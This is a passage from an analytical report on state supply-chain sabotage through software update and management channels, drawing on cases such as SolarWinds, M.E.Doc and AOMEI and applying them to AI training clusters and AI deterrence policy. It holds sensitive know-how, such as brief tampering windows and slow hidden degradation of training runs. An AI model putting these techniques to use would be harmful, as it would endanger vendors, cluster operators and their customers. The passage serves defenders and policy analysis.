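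fast16 is the closest known precedent for the quiet spoiling of AI training that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. The comparison has limits. An expert in explosives has some idea of what a simulation should show, and Symantec thinks an expert might have noticed inconsistencies in the altered results. The developers of a new AI model have less to compare it with, because they do not know in advance exactly how capable it should be.

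### Iran's claim about American network equipment

Iran reported damage in April 2026 without producing any code, the reverse of the fast16 case, in which researchers have the code but no record of the damage it did. On 14 April the Fars news agency said that a "significant" amount of American-made communications equipment had suddenly stopped working during a US attack on Isfahan province. Arab Times' *Iran Says U.S.-Made Network Devices Failed Simultaneously During Attack* (2026), which carries a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, notes that Fars did not specify which attack. A photograph with the story showed the wreckage of an American aircraft from an operation earlier that month, reportedly an attempt to rescue a pilot.

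The accusation covered devices from Cisco, Juniper, Fortinet and the Latvian company MikroTik. Iran had cut itself off from the global internet at the time, so Fars argued that the failures showed "deep-seated sabotage" built into the equipment. Iranian media suggested that a satellite signal or a preset timer had triggered a hidden backdoor. Thubron's *Iran claims US botnets or backdoors disabled routers* describes another theory, that the attackers had already taken control of the devices and assembled them into a botnet, a group of hijacked machines controlled by one operator.

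Fars promised that Iranian laboratories would soon publish technical details, along with evidence that the manufacturers had cooperated with the United States and Israel. When Tom's Hardware covered the story about a week later, nobody had independently verified any of the claims.

American officials have not addressed the specific allegation, but General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said on 2 March that cyber and space operations had disrupted Iran's communications and sensor networks, according to The Record's *Cyber Command disrupted Iranian comms, sensors, top general says*. He did not say how. *Fog, Proxies and Uncertainty*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, notes that he was describing the first 57 hours of the war. If the failures in Isfahan happened in April, his statement is not about them.

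The United States had attacked Iranian networks before. During its strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, it disrupted air defences with a cyberattack on one point in a connected military network, according to unnamed officials quoted in The Record's *US used cyber weapons to disrupt Iranian air defenses during 2025 strikes* (2026). The officials would not say whether that point was a router, a server or something else.

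American hackers could therefore plausibly have disabled routers in Isfahan. They would not have needed the manufacturers' help, because all four companies' products have had serious flaws that an intruder could exploit. The internet blackout does not rule out an ordinary intrusion, since someone could have planted code before it began or worked from inside Iran. The claim that the companies cooperated is the least supported part of the allegation. Bombing and power cuts can make many brands of equipment fail at once, so Iran would need to show altered firmware or records from the devices to support a claim of sabotage.

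The story was useful to China regardless of the evidence. Xinhua distributed it, and the emergency response centre that denies Volt Typhoon exists promoted it as further proof of American backdoors. Fars concluded that a country's cybersecurity "cannot depend on foreign equipment". China has used the same argument to justify replacing American technology with its own.

### An illustration with numbers

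The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that states have planted 1,000 implants, 900 for spying and 100 to prepare for sabotage. A defender who finds one and knows nothing else about it should put the chance that it was planted for sabotage at 10%. The table shows how that chance changes with the kind of organisation targeted. It omits implants in other kinds of organisation.

| Where the implant is | For spying | For sabotage | Chance of sabotage |
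|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign ministries | 450 | 5 | 1% |
| AI clusters | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| Water companies | 20 | 40 | 67% |

The same code is almost certainly meant for spying if it is found in a ministry, and probably meant for sabotage if it is found in a water company. Finding it in an AI cluster doesn't change the estimate, because the example assumes that spies and saboteurs are equally drawn to clusters. That assumption is crude but sensible, since a cluster may hold model weights worth stealing and is also worth disabling.

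The operator of a cluster would therefore learn more from the intruder's behaviour. Suppose the intruder ignored the model weights and studied the cooling system, and saboteurs are four times as likely as spies to do this. The chance of sabotage at the cluster would then rise from 10% to about 31%. The same evidence at a water company would raise it from 67% to 89%.

The results depend heavily on how many implants are assumed to be for sabotage. If only 20 of the 1,000 were, with the same preferences for targets, the chance that an implant found at a water company was for sabotage would be 27%. Nobody outside the intelligence services has a reliable figure for this number, and perhaps nobody inside them does. The example also assumes that each implant has a single fixed purpose, which was not true of the M.E.Doc backdoor.

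### Why a defender may assume the worse purpose

A defender can have good reason to prepare for sabotage even when spying is much more likely. Suppose, in the same example, that checking and rebuilding the AI cluster would cost $5 million and prevent sabotage costing $100 million. The work is worthwhile if the chance of sabotage is above 5%, so the operator should do it at 10%. It would also remove an implant used only for spying, which strengthens the case for doing it.

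Conversely, a defender who fears sabotage may overlook theft. If an intruder has already copied the weights of a valuable model, rebuilding the servers will not undo the theft. For some AI companies, that could be a greater loss than a few weeks of interrupted training, and the urgent task would be to find out what the intruder took.

Governments face a more dangerous version of this problem. In *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017), the political scientist Ben Buchanan argues that states break into one another's networks partly to defend themselves, but that a state that discovers such a break-in cannot easily tell it from preparation for an attack. It may respond by breaking into more of its rival's networks, which frightens the rival in turn. Removing an implant carries little risk of escalation, but retaliating for an attack the other side never planned could start a conflict.

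On the escalation ladder that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, espionage comes just below covert sabotage. A government that found a rival's implant in the management system of its largest cluster would have trouble telling whether the rival was spying or preparing sabotage. A rival that only wanted to spy would do better to avoid update channels and management tools, and to use a source of information that could not also be used to shut the cluster down.

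## How are these attacks found, and what stays hidden?

Defenders can judge an implant's purpose only after they find it. The table compares how six of the attacks were discovered. Dwell time starts at the first malicious delivery to a customer, because investigators often don't know when the attacker entered the vendor's network. Counting from the attacker's entry would give nearly two years for SolarWinds.

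| Attack | First malicious delivery | Discovery | Dwell time | Who noticed, and the clue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | March 2020 | November 2020 | About eight months | FireEye, while tracing a break-in to its own network |
| M.E.Doc | 14 April 2017 | 27 June 2017 | 74 days | Victims, when NotPetya destroyed their data |
| ASUS | June 2018 | 29 January 2019 | Seven to eight months | Kaspersky, which found malicious code in a signed updater |
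| 3CX | March 2023 | 22 to 29 March 2023 | Less than a month | Security companies, whose products raised alerts about the signed application |
| Kaseya | 2 July 2021 | 2 July 2021 | Hours | Victims, when ransomware locked their files |
| iLOBleed | 2020 or earlier | Public in December 2021 | Unknown | Amnpardaz, while investigating servers with repeatedly wiped disks |

In three of the six cases, the attackers revealed themselves by doing damage. The GRU chose to wait 74 days before doing damage through the M.E.Doc backdoor, which might have stayed hidden much longer if the GRU had only used it for spying. Defenders found the other three attacks without damage to alert them.

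### How often does the vendor notice first?

None of the six vendors was clearly the first to notice the attack. Kaseya responded the same day, but by then ransomware was already encrypting files at its customers' clients. By comparison, victims found the first evidence themselves in about half of all the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025.

Vendors have difficulty detecting these attacks because the malicious code runs mostly on customers' machines. ASUS and SolarWinds also misread reports from customers.

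Sometimes the vendor has no record of the attack. Attackers rerouted internet traffic to intercept update requests from customers of Virtualizor, a program for managing virtual servers, and sent back malicious replies. According to a blog post by the company Teramont, those replies never appeared in the vendor's logs, so the vendor cannot list the victims. The vendor described a handful of affected servers, but one hosting provider reported matching changes on five of its 34 servers.

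Two cases made public in November 2026 are more encouraging for vendors. *Supply chain attack* (2026), a report by Kaspersky's industrial-security team, ICS CERT, describes an intrusion at an unnamed software developer. In June 2025 the developer noticed repeated attempts to connect to its administrators' computers from accounts that should not have been using them. It called in Kaspersky, which found traces of a group called BO Team on the first day.

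BO Team usually steals data, cripples the victim's systems with ransomware and boasts about it on Telegram. In this attack on a software developer, it did no damage and kept quiet. It had taken over nearly the whole network, including the backups, the build system and the server that signed finished software, and it was planting extra backdoors in case it lost access. Kaspersky concluded that the group was probably preparing a supply-chain attack and that the developer had apparently stopped it in time. Kaspersky also recovered part of a log the intruders had deleted and found that they had tried to open the documentation for a tool that helps detect supply-chain attacks.

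The other case is cPGuard, a security program for Linux web servers. On 2 November 2026 an attacker used a stolen key to upload fake updates to the storage of its maker, OPSSHIELD. *Poisoned cPGuard update hits thousands of web hosting servers* (Zorz, 2026) reports that about 2,950 customer servers installed them in just over 70 minutes. The updates ran with full administrator rights, copied passwords and login keys, and left a backdoor. *cPGuard Update Channel Hijacked to Backdoor Linux Servers and Collect Password Hashes* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the attacker is known to have retrieved 32 of the resulting files, each linked to one customer's server. This is an early count and may rise.

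OPSSHIELD's *cPGuard security advisory* (2026) says the company detected the attack within 12 hours but doesn't explain how. The 70-minute figure may be too low, because the advisory's sample log entries show one server installing five of the fake versions over ten hours. These entries may be only illustrations, but if they are real, the fake updates were available until about the time OPSSHIELD noticed them.

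cPGuard itself had reacted to the attacker the evening before. Duggan (2026), in *cPGuard's Own Update Channel Shipped a Root Backdoor to About 2,950 Servers*, relays OPSSHIELD's timeline. The attacker ordered a free trial under a false identity and installed it to study how it worked, and the program banned the attacker twice. About an hour after the second ban, the attacker was running commands on OPSSHIELD's billing server. A product that guards thousands of web servers presumably bans people all day, so these warnings would have been easy to overlook.

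The public record probably makes vendors look worse than they are, because a company that catches an intruder before releasing anything harmful has little reason to publicise the intrusion. Kaspersky's report on the software developer came out 17 months after the intrusion, and the developer is still anonymous.

### Minutes of tampering at AOMEI

AOMEI Technology, a company registered in Hong Kong, makes Backupper, a program for backing up Windows computers. Backupper regularly contacts AOMEI's servers for updates and promotional pop-ups. Two small settings files control what it does next. One contains the address of a package to download and a checksum, a short number used to confirm that the right file has arrived. The other specifies what Backupper should display and run.

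Backupper did not verify that either file came from AOMEI. The checksum gave no protection because it was in the same file as the download address, so anyone who could change the address could also change the checksum to match. The Hacker News' *Attackers Tampered with AOMEI Backupper's Update Servers for Minutes* (2026) notes that the attackers did not need to exploit any flaw in the program on customers' computers.

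Between April and July 2026, attackers repeatedly altered these files on AOMEI's servers and restored the originals five to ten minutes later. A copy of Backupper that checked during those minutes downloaded and ran a backdoor; otherwise it received genuine files. Investigators confirmed tampering for ten minutes on 28 May, six on 16 July and five on 20 July, and think there were probably more cases. Google's *Investigating Ephemeral Supply Chain Tampering* (2026) says its researchers had never seen a supply-chain compromise with such short bursts.

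The confirmed periods total 21 minutes. Someone who inspected AOMEI's files at one random moment in those four months would have had about a 1 in 8,000 chance of seeing the altered versions. An automatic hourly check would have had less than a one in three chance of catching even one of the three periods. A check every four minutes would have caught them all.

The short bursts also missed most customers. If every copy of Backupper checked for updates once a day at a random time, the three bursts would have reached about 1.5% of them. Google identified victims in 11 countries, in sectors including telecommunications, IT services and higher education, and said the true number was probably higher. Google considered the targeting opportunistic, while the security researchers who discovered the attack called the bursts "highly targeted". Google's description fits the evidence better, unless the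 attackers knew when a particular computer would check for updates.

Santharam, Kumar D and Somasundaram work for ManageEngine, which sells IT-management and security software. Their paper, *AOMEI Backupper supply-chain compromise* (2026), explains that on 28 May the company's monitoring program recorded Backupper installing Radmin, a commercial tool for controlling computers remotely, at one customer. A backup program has no obvious reason to do that. The same thing happened at a second, unconnected customer in another country.

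One of the customers raised the matter with ManageEngine on 7 June. By then the program that had installed the backdoor had deleted itself, and the researchers found no match for it on VirusTotal, a public malware-scanning service. But the monitoring program had recorded which program started which, so the researchers could trace the installation back to AOMEI's own pop-up system. Radmin exposed the attackers, although they were using it largely as cover for their own implant and never switched on its remote-control server.

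ManageEngine warned AOMEI in June about tampering with its software updates. *AOMEI yet to notify customers after hackers hijacked its software updates* (Martin and Greig, 2026) reports that AOMEI first attributed the problem to someone altering the update on its way to customers. It fixed some possible weaknesses but could not find the cause, and the attackers struck at least twice more. AOMEI found traces of the intrusion in its server logs only after ManageEngine told it in July exactly when the tampering had happened.

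Google and ManageEngine made the attack public in mid-October, more than four months after the first detection. On 20 October AOMEI still had not identified or notified the infected customers. Repairing its servers had not removed the backdoor from the customers' computers, and many customers had no reason to suspect anything.

Nobody has identified the attackers. Their malware stopped if a computer appeared to be in China, but ManageEngine's researchers cautioned that this does not show where the attackers were. The attackers might have wanted to avoid the local police or certain security companies, or to mislead investigators.

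### Why the known attacks give a misleading average

The AOMEI attack was discovered because ManageEngine's program happened to be running on two computers that checked for updates in the right ten minutes. Lists of known attacks leave out any similar operations that went undetected, so the average dwell time in those lists understates how long attackers stay hidden.

An example with invented figures shows how large the error can be. Suppose governments began ten operations through vendors five years ago. Investigators found six of them, after 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 and 10 months, and the other four are still hidden. Three of the six had achieved their aim before anyone found them.

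| | The six known operations | All ten operations |
|---|---|---|
| Average dwell time | 4.7 months | At least 27 months |
| Median dwell time | 3.5 months | 9 months |
| Share that succeeded | 50% | Between 30% and 70% |

The true average is nearly six times what investigators would calculate, and it rises every month the four stay hidden. The median is less sensitive but still more than doubles.

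The success rate is harder to correct because nobody knows whether the hidden operations worked. The rate is 30% if all four failed and 70% if all four succeeded. Nobody knows the real number of hidden operations either. If there were 40 instead of four, the success rate could be anything from 7% to 93%.

Some failed attacks also stay hidden. A vendor may expel an intruder without telling anyone, and an attacker may give up without leaving a trace. We therefore cannot tell whether the known cases make these operations look more successful or less successful than they are.

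Google has high confidence that attackers still rarely corrupt a vendor's own software, unlike the open-source packages that anyone can publish. The number of malicious packages that researchers identified rose by 1,444% from 2024 to 2025. Google sees more intrusions than almost anyone, and attacks on vendors' software probably are rare compared with malicious packages. But part of the difference may be that malicious packages are easier to find. Researchers can download and scan every public package, while an altered update from a private company may reach only a few customers for a few minutes.

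### Why signature checks were not enough

The corrupted programs from SolarWinds, ASUS and 3CX all carried valid signatures, so customers' computers accepted them. From 8 April to 5 May 2026, the official website of DAEMON Tools Lite, a Windows program, also offered a signed installer that contained a backdoor, according to infosecge's *Daemon Tools Supply Chain Attack (April–May 2026)*. Kaspersky found this attack too.

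The AOMEI and Virtualizor software on customers' machines didn't check for a signature on the files used in the attacks. It relied on an encrypted connection, which protects a file on its way from the server, but not if an attacker has changed the file on the server or diverted the connection. Signing the settings files would probably have stopped the AOMEI attack, as long as the company kept the signing key off the server. A signature check would not have helped Kaseya's customers, because the attackers sent commands through a management server from which the clients' machines already accepted commands.

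### Which other defences would have worked?

A reproducible build produces exactly the same program every time someone runs it with the same source code and tools. Two teams can build a release separately and compare the results, and any difference is a reason to stop the release. Making builds reproducible takes effort because build tools often insert details that vary, such as the date. SolarWinds adopted a similar method after it was attacked. That method would have exposed the Orion backdoor, which the attackers added during the build.

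This comparison fails if the attackers change the stored source code, because both teams then build the same backdoor. It also fails if both teams use the same corrupted tool, such as the linker that Kaspersky found while investigating the ASUS attackers. Customers without access to the source code have to trust the vendor or an outside auditor to make the comparison.

A public release log permanently lists the fingerprints of every file a vendor has released. Anyone can read it, and nobody can change old entries unnoticed. Customers' computers refuse any file that is not on the list, so an attacker who controls the download server must either add the malicious file to the log, leaving lasting evidence, or have it rejected. Serving the malicious file only briefly would be much less useful to the attacker, because the entry would remain after the original files were restored. To work at AOMEI,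 the log would have had to cover the settings files and promotional packages as well as the program.

A release log would not have stopped the SolarWinds attack, because the company believed its altered updates were genuine and would have listed them in the log. A vendor needs both reproducible builds, which catch tampering that happens before it approves a release, and release logs, which catch files it never approved.

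Behaviour monitoring looks for programs doing things they normally don't. It exposed the AOMEI attack and raised the first alerts about 3CX. PatchDayAlert's *A valid signature is not a vouch* points out that one sign in the DAEMON Tools case was Notepad, a simple text editor, connecting to the internet. But someone has to recognise what an alert means, and the Justice Department noticed suspicious traffic from Orion without recognising what it meant. Attackers also try to avoid being noticed. CyCraft's *Analysis of Official Security Software CPE Update Package Manipulation* describes a corrupted update to a Taiwanese security product that installed the real update normally, so users had no obvious reason to suspect it. The AOMEI malware stopped if it found certain security products.

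Organisations can also allow each server to contact only approved addresses. This would probably have cut SUNBURST off from its operators, but it would not have stopped the M.E.Doc backdoor, which used the vendor's real update server. The cPGuard attacker also used a vendor server, storing the stolen files on OPSSHIELD's licensing server and collecting them later. Alum (2026) notes in *cPGuard Update Hijack* that a rule trusting the vendor's servers would not have flagged this. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Google uncovers brief AOMEI supply chain malware attack* that the first download in one of the AOMEI bursts came from Google's public cloud storage, which may have helped it pass company filters.

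Nobody has tested these defences against the original attacks, so the table gives estimates based on how each attack worked.

| Attack | Reproducible builds | Public release log | Behaviour monitoring | Limits on outgoing traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | Yes | No | Possibly | Probably |
| M.E.Doc | Only if the attackers left the stored source code clean | No | Unlikely before 27 June | No |
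| ASUS | No; the attackers bypassed the build | Probably | Unlikely on most machines | Only the second program |
| 3CX | Probably | No | Yes; it did | Possibly |
| Kaseya | No | No | In some cases | No |
| AOMEI | No; the attackers bypassed the build | Yes, if it covered all the files | Yes; it did | Partly |
| cPGuard | No; the attacker bypassed the build | Probably | Unclear | No |

None of the four would reliably have caught iLOBleed. The attackers could install it without HPE's updates, and it ran where ordinary monitoring programs could not observe it. Firmware attestation would have had a better chance of catching it.

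Limits on outgoing traffic protect better against spies than against saboteurs, because spies have to get the stolen data out. A saboteur can put a list of targets and a date into the code before releasing it, much as the ASUS attackers built in their list of network addresses, and the code can then do its damage without contacting anyone. Monitoring may also come too late if the first unusual thing a program does is erase the disk. The checks made before installation matter most against sabotage, but few vendors currently let customers make them.

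## How much of an AI cluster could such an attack reach, and for how long?

Operators of AI clusters cannot inspect most of their vendors' code, but they choose when to install it and on how many servers at a time. A careful operator can therefore stop an obviously faulty update while only a small share of the cluster has it. Operators have less protection against an update that seems to work, or against an intruder who takes over the software that manages every server.

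### Who supplies each layer

| Layer | Usual supplier | Usual route for updates |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips and their drivers | The chip maker | Packages that the operator adds to a master copy of the servers' software |
| Network cards and switches | The chip maker or a network company | A separate firmware package for each type of device |
| Server firmware, including the BMC | The server maker or the chip maker | Signed packages, through a management tool |
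| Storage | Storage companies and disk makers | The vendor's own packages, often with help from its engineers |
| Scheduling software, which assigns jobs to servers | Open-source projects, or companies that package their code | The whole cluster at once |
| Power and cooling | The server maker inside the rack; industrial-control companies for the building | Firmware packages for the rack; contractors for the building |
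| Support | Each vendor's engineers | Remote sessions or visits |

NVIDIA supplies much of the firmware in a cluster built to its designs. Its GB200 system is a rack of AI servers, switches and power supplies that works as a unit. NVIDIA issues separate firmware files for the rack's network cards, switches, switch management controllers and power shelves. Its *GB200/GB300 Rack Firmware Update* lists more for the controllers on the server trays. An attacker who corrupted one of these files would reach one layer of the system. An attacker with deep access to NVIDIA's build and signing systems might reach several, depending on how much those products share.

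NVIDIA also supplies Base Command Manager, which sets up and monitors these clusters. It runs on a server called the head node, installs software on the other servers from master copies called images, and can update the firmware of the GB200's server trays. Like Kaseya's VSA or Microsoft's Intune, it is a remote-management tool, so an intruder who controlled the head node could probably disrupt the whole cluster without corrupting any vendor's product.

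The largest operators depend less on any one vendor's tools. Meta (2024) says it designs its own training hardware and schedules maintenance with its own software, which handles a million operations a day across the company's data centres. But it still works closely with vendors to update more than 50 different components.

### How a cluster differs from an office network

NotPetya and the Stryker attack hit office laptops and ordinary servers. An office laptop usually takes updates automatically and works on its own, so its failure stops one person's work. The servers in an AI cluster are much more alike than office machines, so code that disables one would probably disable most of the others. They also work together, with Meta's largest training jobs running on thousands of servers at once. Even a slightly slow server is "extremely damaging" because the rest have to wait for it.

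A count of infected machines can therefore understate the immediate effect. Suppose a cluster of 10,000 servers is running ten jobs on 1,000 servers each, and 100 servers fail. If the failures are scattered at random, each job loses about ten servers and all ten jobs almost certainly stop, although 99% of the cluster still works. If the 100 servers are all in the same part of the cluster, perhaps only one job stops.

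But recovery from a small failure is quick. Training programs regularly save their progress in files called checkpoints. The operator can replace the failed servers with spares and restart each job from its last checkpoint, losing perhaps a few hours of work.

### How operators install updates

Meta updates its servers through what it calls a maintenance train: it takes a small group out of service, applies all the waiting updates, returns the group to work and moves on to the next. The train stops automatically if too many servers fail, and the system withdraws updates that cause failures. New updates also go through trial phases before they reach the whole fleet.

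In Meta's data centres generally, the servers in one rack form a group, and no more than a fixed share of them, such as 25%, can update at once, according to *Cost-Aware Duration Prediction for Software Upgrades in Datacenters* (Ding, Gao and colleagues). *PIMS* (Leonhardi, Kalyvianaki and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta aims to install a new operating system on all of its millions of servers within 45 days and new firmware within 90.

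Smaller operators may have less protection. Meta notes that they can often update a whole cluster in one maintenance period, which is simpler but exposes every server at once.

Many operators keep internal copies of their software. NVIDIA's *Update and Upgrade Best Practices* recommends saving a copy of a working image before changing it, and finishing the changes on the head node before installing the new image elsewhere. Omnia, a toolkit for building clusters, copies update files to a local store, then rebuilds the image from them. *Management rollout*, from HPE, explains how to test a new image on the management servers of HPE supercomputers.

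Internal copies of updates would have been a good defence against the attack on AOMEI, whose servers offered malicious files for only minutes at a time. An operator who downloads an update once a month would probably have missed them. But if that one download contains the malicious code, every server in the cluster will later receive it from the internal copy.

Operators also freeze versions. NVIDIA's *DGX OS* tells customers to lock certain packages so that they stay unchanged until a planned upgrade. At Meta, all servers on a training job run the same version of the software closest to the job, although the drivers and firmware beneath it may differ for a while. Some jobs can also postpone maintenance.

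Some clusters go a long time between updates. NVIDIA (2025) gives guidance on upgrading Base Command Manager from version 10.23.12 to version 10.25.03. If those numbers stand for years and months, some customers were running software about 15 months old. SolarWinds customers could download the altered Orion updates for only about ten weeks. A cluster updated as rarely as those customers' could have avoided such an attack entirely, but it would also have missed 15 months of security fixes.

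Scheduling software is an exception to gradual updating. NVIDIA says updates to Slurm and Kubernetes, the two scheduling systems its guide covers, must reach all devices in a cluster at the same time. An operator can try the new version on a separate test cluster, but cannot install it on 1% of the real one first.

Finally, operators can separate the management network from the cluster's other networks. NVIDIA's deployment guide describes setting up the compute network, the storage network and the management route to the servers as separate steps. Separation makes it harder for someone running a job on the cluster to reach the BMCs, but it does not keep out an intruder on the head node, which needs access to the management network.

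### A staged update on 10,000 servers

A hypothetical operator installs an update gradually on 10,000 servers, in three stages of a week each. The update goes to 1% of the servers on the first day, 10% in total a week later, and all of them a week after that. The operator stops the installation as soon as any server visibly fails.

| When the fault appears | Servers with the update when the operator stops | Share of the fleet |
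|---|---|---|
| Within hours of installation | 100 | 1% |
| Ten days after installation | 1,000 | 10% |
| Three weeks after installation | 10,000 | 100% |

If the operator had updated all 10,000 servers on the first day, even a fault that appeared within hours would have hit them all. Staging reduces the damage from such a fault by 99%.

It also helps with the ten-day fault. When the first 100 servers fail, the other 900 have had the update for only three days, so the operator can probably remove it before they fail too. This works because most engineering faults depend on how long a machine has run the new code. But an attacker can make the damage happen everywhere at once, as the GRU did when it sent NotPetya to M.E.Doc's users in one morning.

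Meta's slower pace leaves more time to detect a corrupted update. If its 90-day target for firmware applied to this fleet and the work proceeded evenly, about 111 servers would receive the update each day. After two weeks, the longest that the SolarWinds backdoor stayed inactive, about 1,600 servers would have it. At the 45-day pace for operating systems, the number would be about 3,100. A slow rollout also delays security fixes, so Meta keeps a faster process for emergencies. An attacker could benefit from that process if the corrupted update looked urgent.

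Small faults are harder to notice than sudden failures. In *Operating Tens of Thousands of GPUs on Hyperscalers*, Hoffman and Smith (2026) write that a failure rate of just 0.01% among 10,000 AI chips guarantees a failure every day. If that is the daily rate, a cluster of 10,000 servers with eight chips each would average eight failures a day, and a bad update that doubled the rate would raise the average to 16.

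| Stage | Normal failures in a week | Failures with the bad update |
|---|---|---|
| 100 servers | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 servers | 5.6 | 11.2 |
| 10,000 servers | 56 | 112 |

Nobody could reliably detect the change in the first stage. The second stage might raise suspicion, but the change would become unmistakable only once every server had the update. The operator would still have to work out whether the cause was the update, a bad batch of chips or hot weather.

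Staging gives good protection against updates that fail quickly and obviously. It does not guarantee that the code is harmless, that it will behave the same way later, or that the first servers are typical of the rest. It also applies only to the update channel. A command from a management tool may reach the whole cluster without passing through the stages, and self-spreading code such as NotPetya bypasses them.

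### Outage, hardware loss and slow degradation

An attack could temporarily stop a cluster, destroy its equipment, or leave it running but producing worse results. No state is publicly known to have done any of these to an AI cluster through an update or management channel, so the delays in the table are rough estimates based on other kinds of attack.

| Disruption | Closest public precedent | Possible delay to an AI project |
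|---|---|---|
| Outage | The wiping of Stryker's devices and Viasat's modems | Days to weeks |
| Lasting hardware loss | Stuxnet's damage to centrifuges; no public case of mass damage to servers | Months, if replacement chips are scarce |
| Slow degradation | fast16's false simulation results | Unknown; perhaps the length of a wasted training run |

The best evidence is on outages. Maersk replaced most of its machines in about ten days, and Stryker's disruption lasted more than three weeks. An AI cluster might recover faster, because an operator with clean images can reinstall thousands of similar servers over the network. But the operator would first have to check that the attackers had not altered the images, the head node or the BMCs. Losing the checkpoints could set the operator back further than the outage, because a three-month-old training run would have to start again. Keeping a copy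 that the cluster's administrators cannot erase would prevent that.

Stuxnet caused lasting damage, but it is only a loose precedent for an attack on an AI cluster because it made centrifuges spin out of control and did not arrive through a vendor's update. The Viasat attack is closer in method, but it left the modems physically intact. Nobody has publicly documented corrupted firmware ruining servers on a large scale. An AI company's servers would be much harder to replace than office PCs.

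Slow degradation is the kind of sabotage with the strongest precedents for staying secret. Zero Day cites David Albright's estimate that engineers would probably not have noticed if fast16 had lowered the correct values by 1% to 5%. Stuxnet's makers preferred small, repeated damage whose cause engineers could not identify, and Stuxnet went undetected for three years.

Ordinary faults in AI clusters can help hide such an attack. Meta says that problems in its AI software are often hard to locate. Ding and colleagues found that when updates overrun their allotted time, staff cannot easily tell slow servers from faulty ones without expensive inspections. But operators have strong commercial reasons to look for weak servers, and Meta has worked with NVIDIA on detailed health checks that run as it installs updates.

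A slowdown would also have to last a long time to matter. A cluster that secretly ran 5% slower would take 14 months to lose as much work as it would in a three-week outage. Spoiling the model could do more damage. Developers who discovered after a three-month training run that the result was useless would lose those three months, plus the time spent looking for the cause. To guard against this, they could follow SentinelOne's advice about fast16 and check results on a separate system. They could repeat a small part of the training on another cluster with separately obtained software, although repeating all of it would double the cost.

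Attackers could also try to spoil a model through its training data. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a proposed set of rules for defending against the most capable attackers, requires AI developers to hold outside data in an isolated area and screen it before use. It acknowledges that current screening is not good enough against a sophisticated attacker and warns that coordinated attacks on software and data could reinforce each other.

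### Would the delay be long enough to deter a rival?

Hendrycks and colleagues base their case for deterrence on the view that sabotaging a project would be easy and defending it impractical. Burying a large data centre, for example, could make construction take three to five times as long, and insiders and hackers could still get in. They do not claim that a single cyberattack would be enough, since states could escalate.

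In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that the threat of sabotage is strong enough. They argue that cyberattacks alone may not stop AI development, that a country can rebuild a destroyed data centre, and that developers can move training elsewhere. A government unsure whether its attack would work cannot make a convincing threat. It would also have to fear retaliation, since the United States said in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

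The precedents mostly support Wildeford and Delaney's view of how long an outage would last. When they wrote, they estimated that China was about six months behind the United States in AI. A three-week outage would use up about 12% of such a lead. A company like Meta, which has nearly a hundred AI clusters, could also plausibly move the work to another cluster, though few of them may be large enough for its biggest training runs.

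*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, by the political scientist Arnold (2025), raises a different objection, that states may not know when to attack. They can count a rival's chips and data centres but may not be able to see an advance in its algorithms. Arnold cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. A government could miss a real breakthrough, or sabotage a rival that was only stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service. Arnold also thinks that a breakthrough could come too fast for anyone to respond, and that the spying needed to watch for one could itself cause a crisis.

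Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that many of these dangers come from the race for superintelligence and would exist without their proposal. They reject the comparison with nuclear retaliation because the sabotage they describe would come before a rival succeeded, not after an attack. For the same reason, they say, sabotage can deter even if nobody can prove who did it. They expect the most dangerous stage, in which AI systems develop their successors without human help, to take months or years. David Abecassis, another critic they answer, thinks it could take days or weeks.

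That disagreement matters a great deal for attacks through updates. The SVR was inside SolarWinds for about 14 months before customers received the first backdoor. A state that began such an operation only when it saw a rival's breakthrough would almost certainly be too late, even on Hendrycks and Khoja's timetable. It would need to gain access in advance, and the rival might find and remove that access before the crisis.

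Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, argue that a country gains little by giving up its AI programme voluntarily if the punishment for continuing is losing it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat of sabotage is useful even if it does not stop the rival, because it forces the rival to spend money on defence and may steer it towards less dangerous research. They see sabotage partly as a way to push states into negotiations. Zero Day describes a similar purpose for Stuxnet and fast16, which apparently aimed to delay Iran's nuclear programme long enough to bring the country back to talks.

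This reply is reasonable, but it supports a weaker claim. Making a rival's project slower and more expensive is much easier than making the rival abandon it, and the known attacks through updates and management tools are evidence only that the easier goal is achievable. They caused delays of weeks, and the attackers usually lost their access once the victims knew about it. A state that wanted to stop a rival for longer would need several independent ways in, or would have to resort to the physical attacks that make its threat so risky.

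Secrecy also makes deterrence harder. A victim may not need to know who sabotaged it, as Hendrycks and Khoja argue, but it must at least know that sabotage is possible and likely. An attack mistaken for bad luck can slow a project without deterring anyone. If a government revealed its access to make the threat believable, the rival would have a good chance of removing that access.

### The 2026 agenda for AI security

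For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 specialists in industry, government and research what would do most to improve AI security. The specialists ranked a national strategy for deterring other states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems as the most important task. The strategy did not make a separate list of the ten most cost-effective tasks, because that list also took into account how hard each task would be.

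Most attention still goes to theft and to the behaviour of AI systems. Of the ten most important priorities, only the deterrence strategy mentions sabotage in its short description. Two others are about hardware to protect a model's weights and data.

Gekker and colleagues say that the United States has not made clear what it would do if a foreign government attacked a private AI company's infrastructure. They propose a detailed, largely secret policy for officials and a shorter public statement that leaves some doubt about the exact response. Possible responses include sanctions and diplomatic penalties. They warn that publicly naming AI clusters as strategic assets could advertise them as targets.

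Their proposal conflicts with that of Hendrycks and colleagues, who want rival AI projects to remain vulnerable to one another. If the United States convinced other governments that it would punish sabotage severely, those governments would have less reason to attempt it, so an American company racing for dominance would have less to fear.

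## How far do Western vendors' update channels reach into Chinese AI clusters?

Each year, saboteurs have fewer ways into Chinese AI clusters through Western suppliers. NVIDIA's share of the new AI chips sold in China has fallen to about a third, and Chinese companies now make their own processors, server firmware and management controllers. These clusters still contain plenty of Western technology, but much of it has no connection to the company that designed it. The closest ties to Western vendors are outside China, in data centres where Chinese companies rent NVIDIA chips.

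### Design, updates and direct contact

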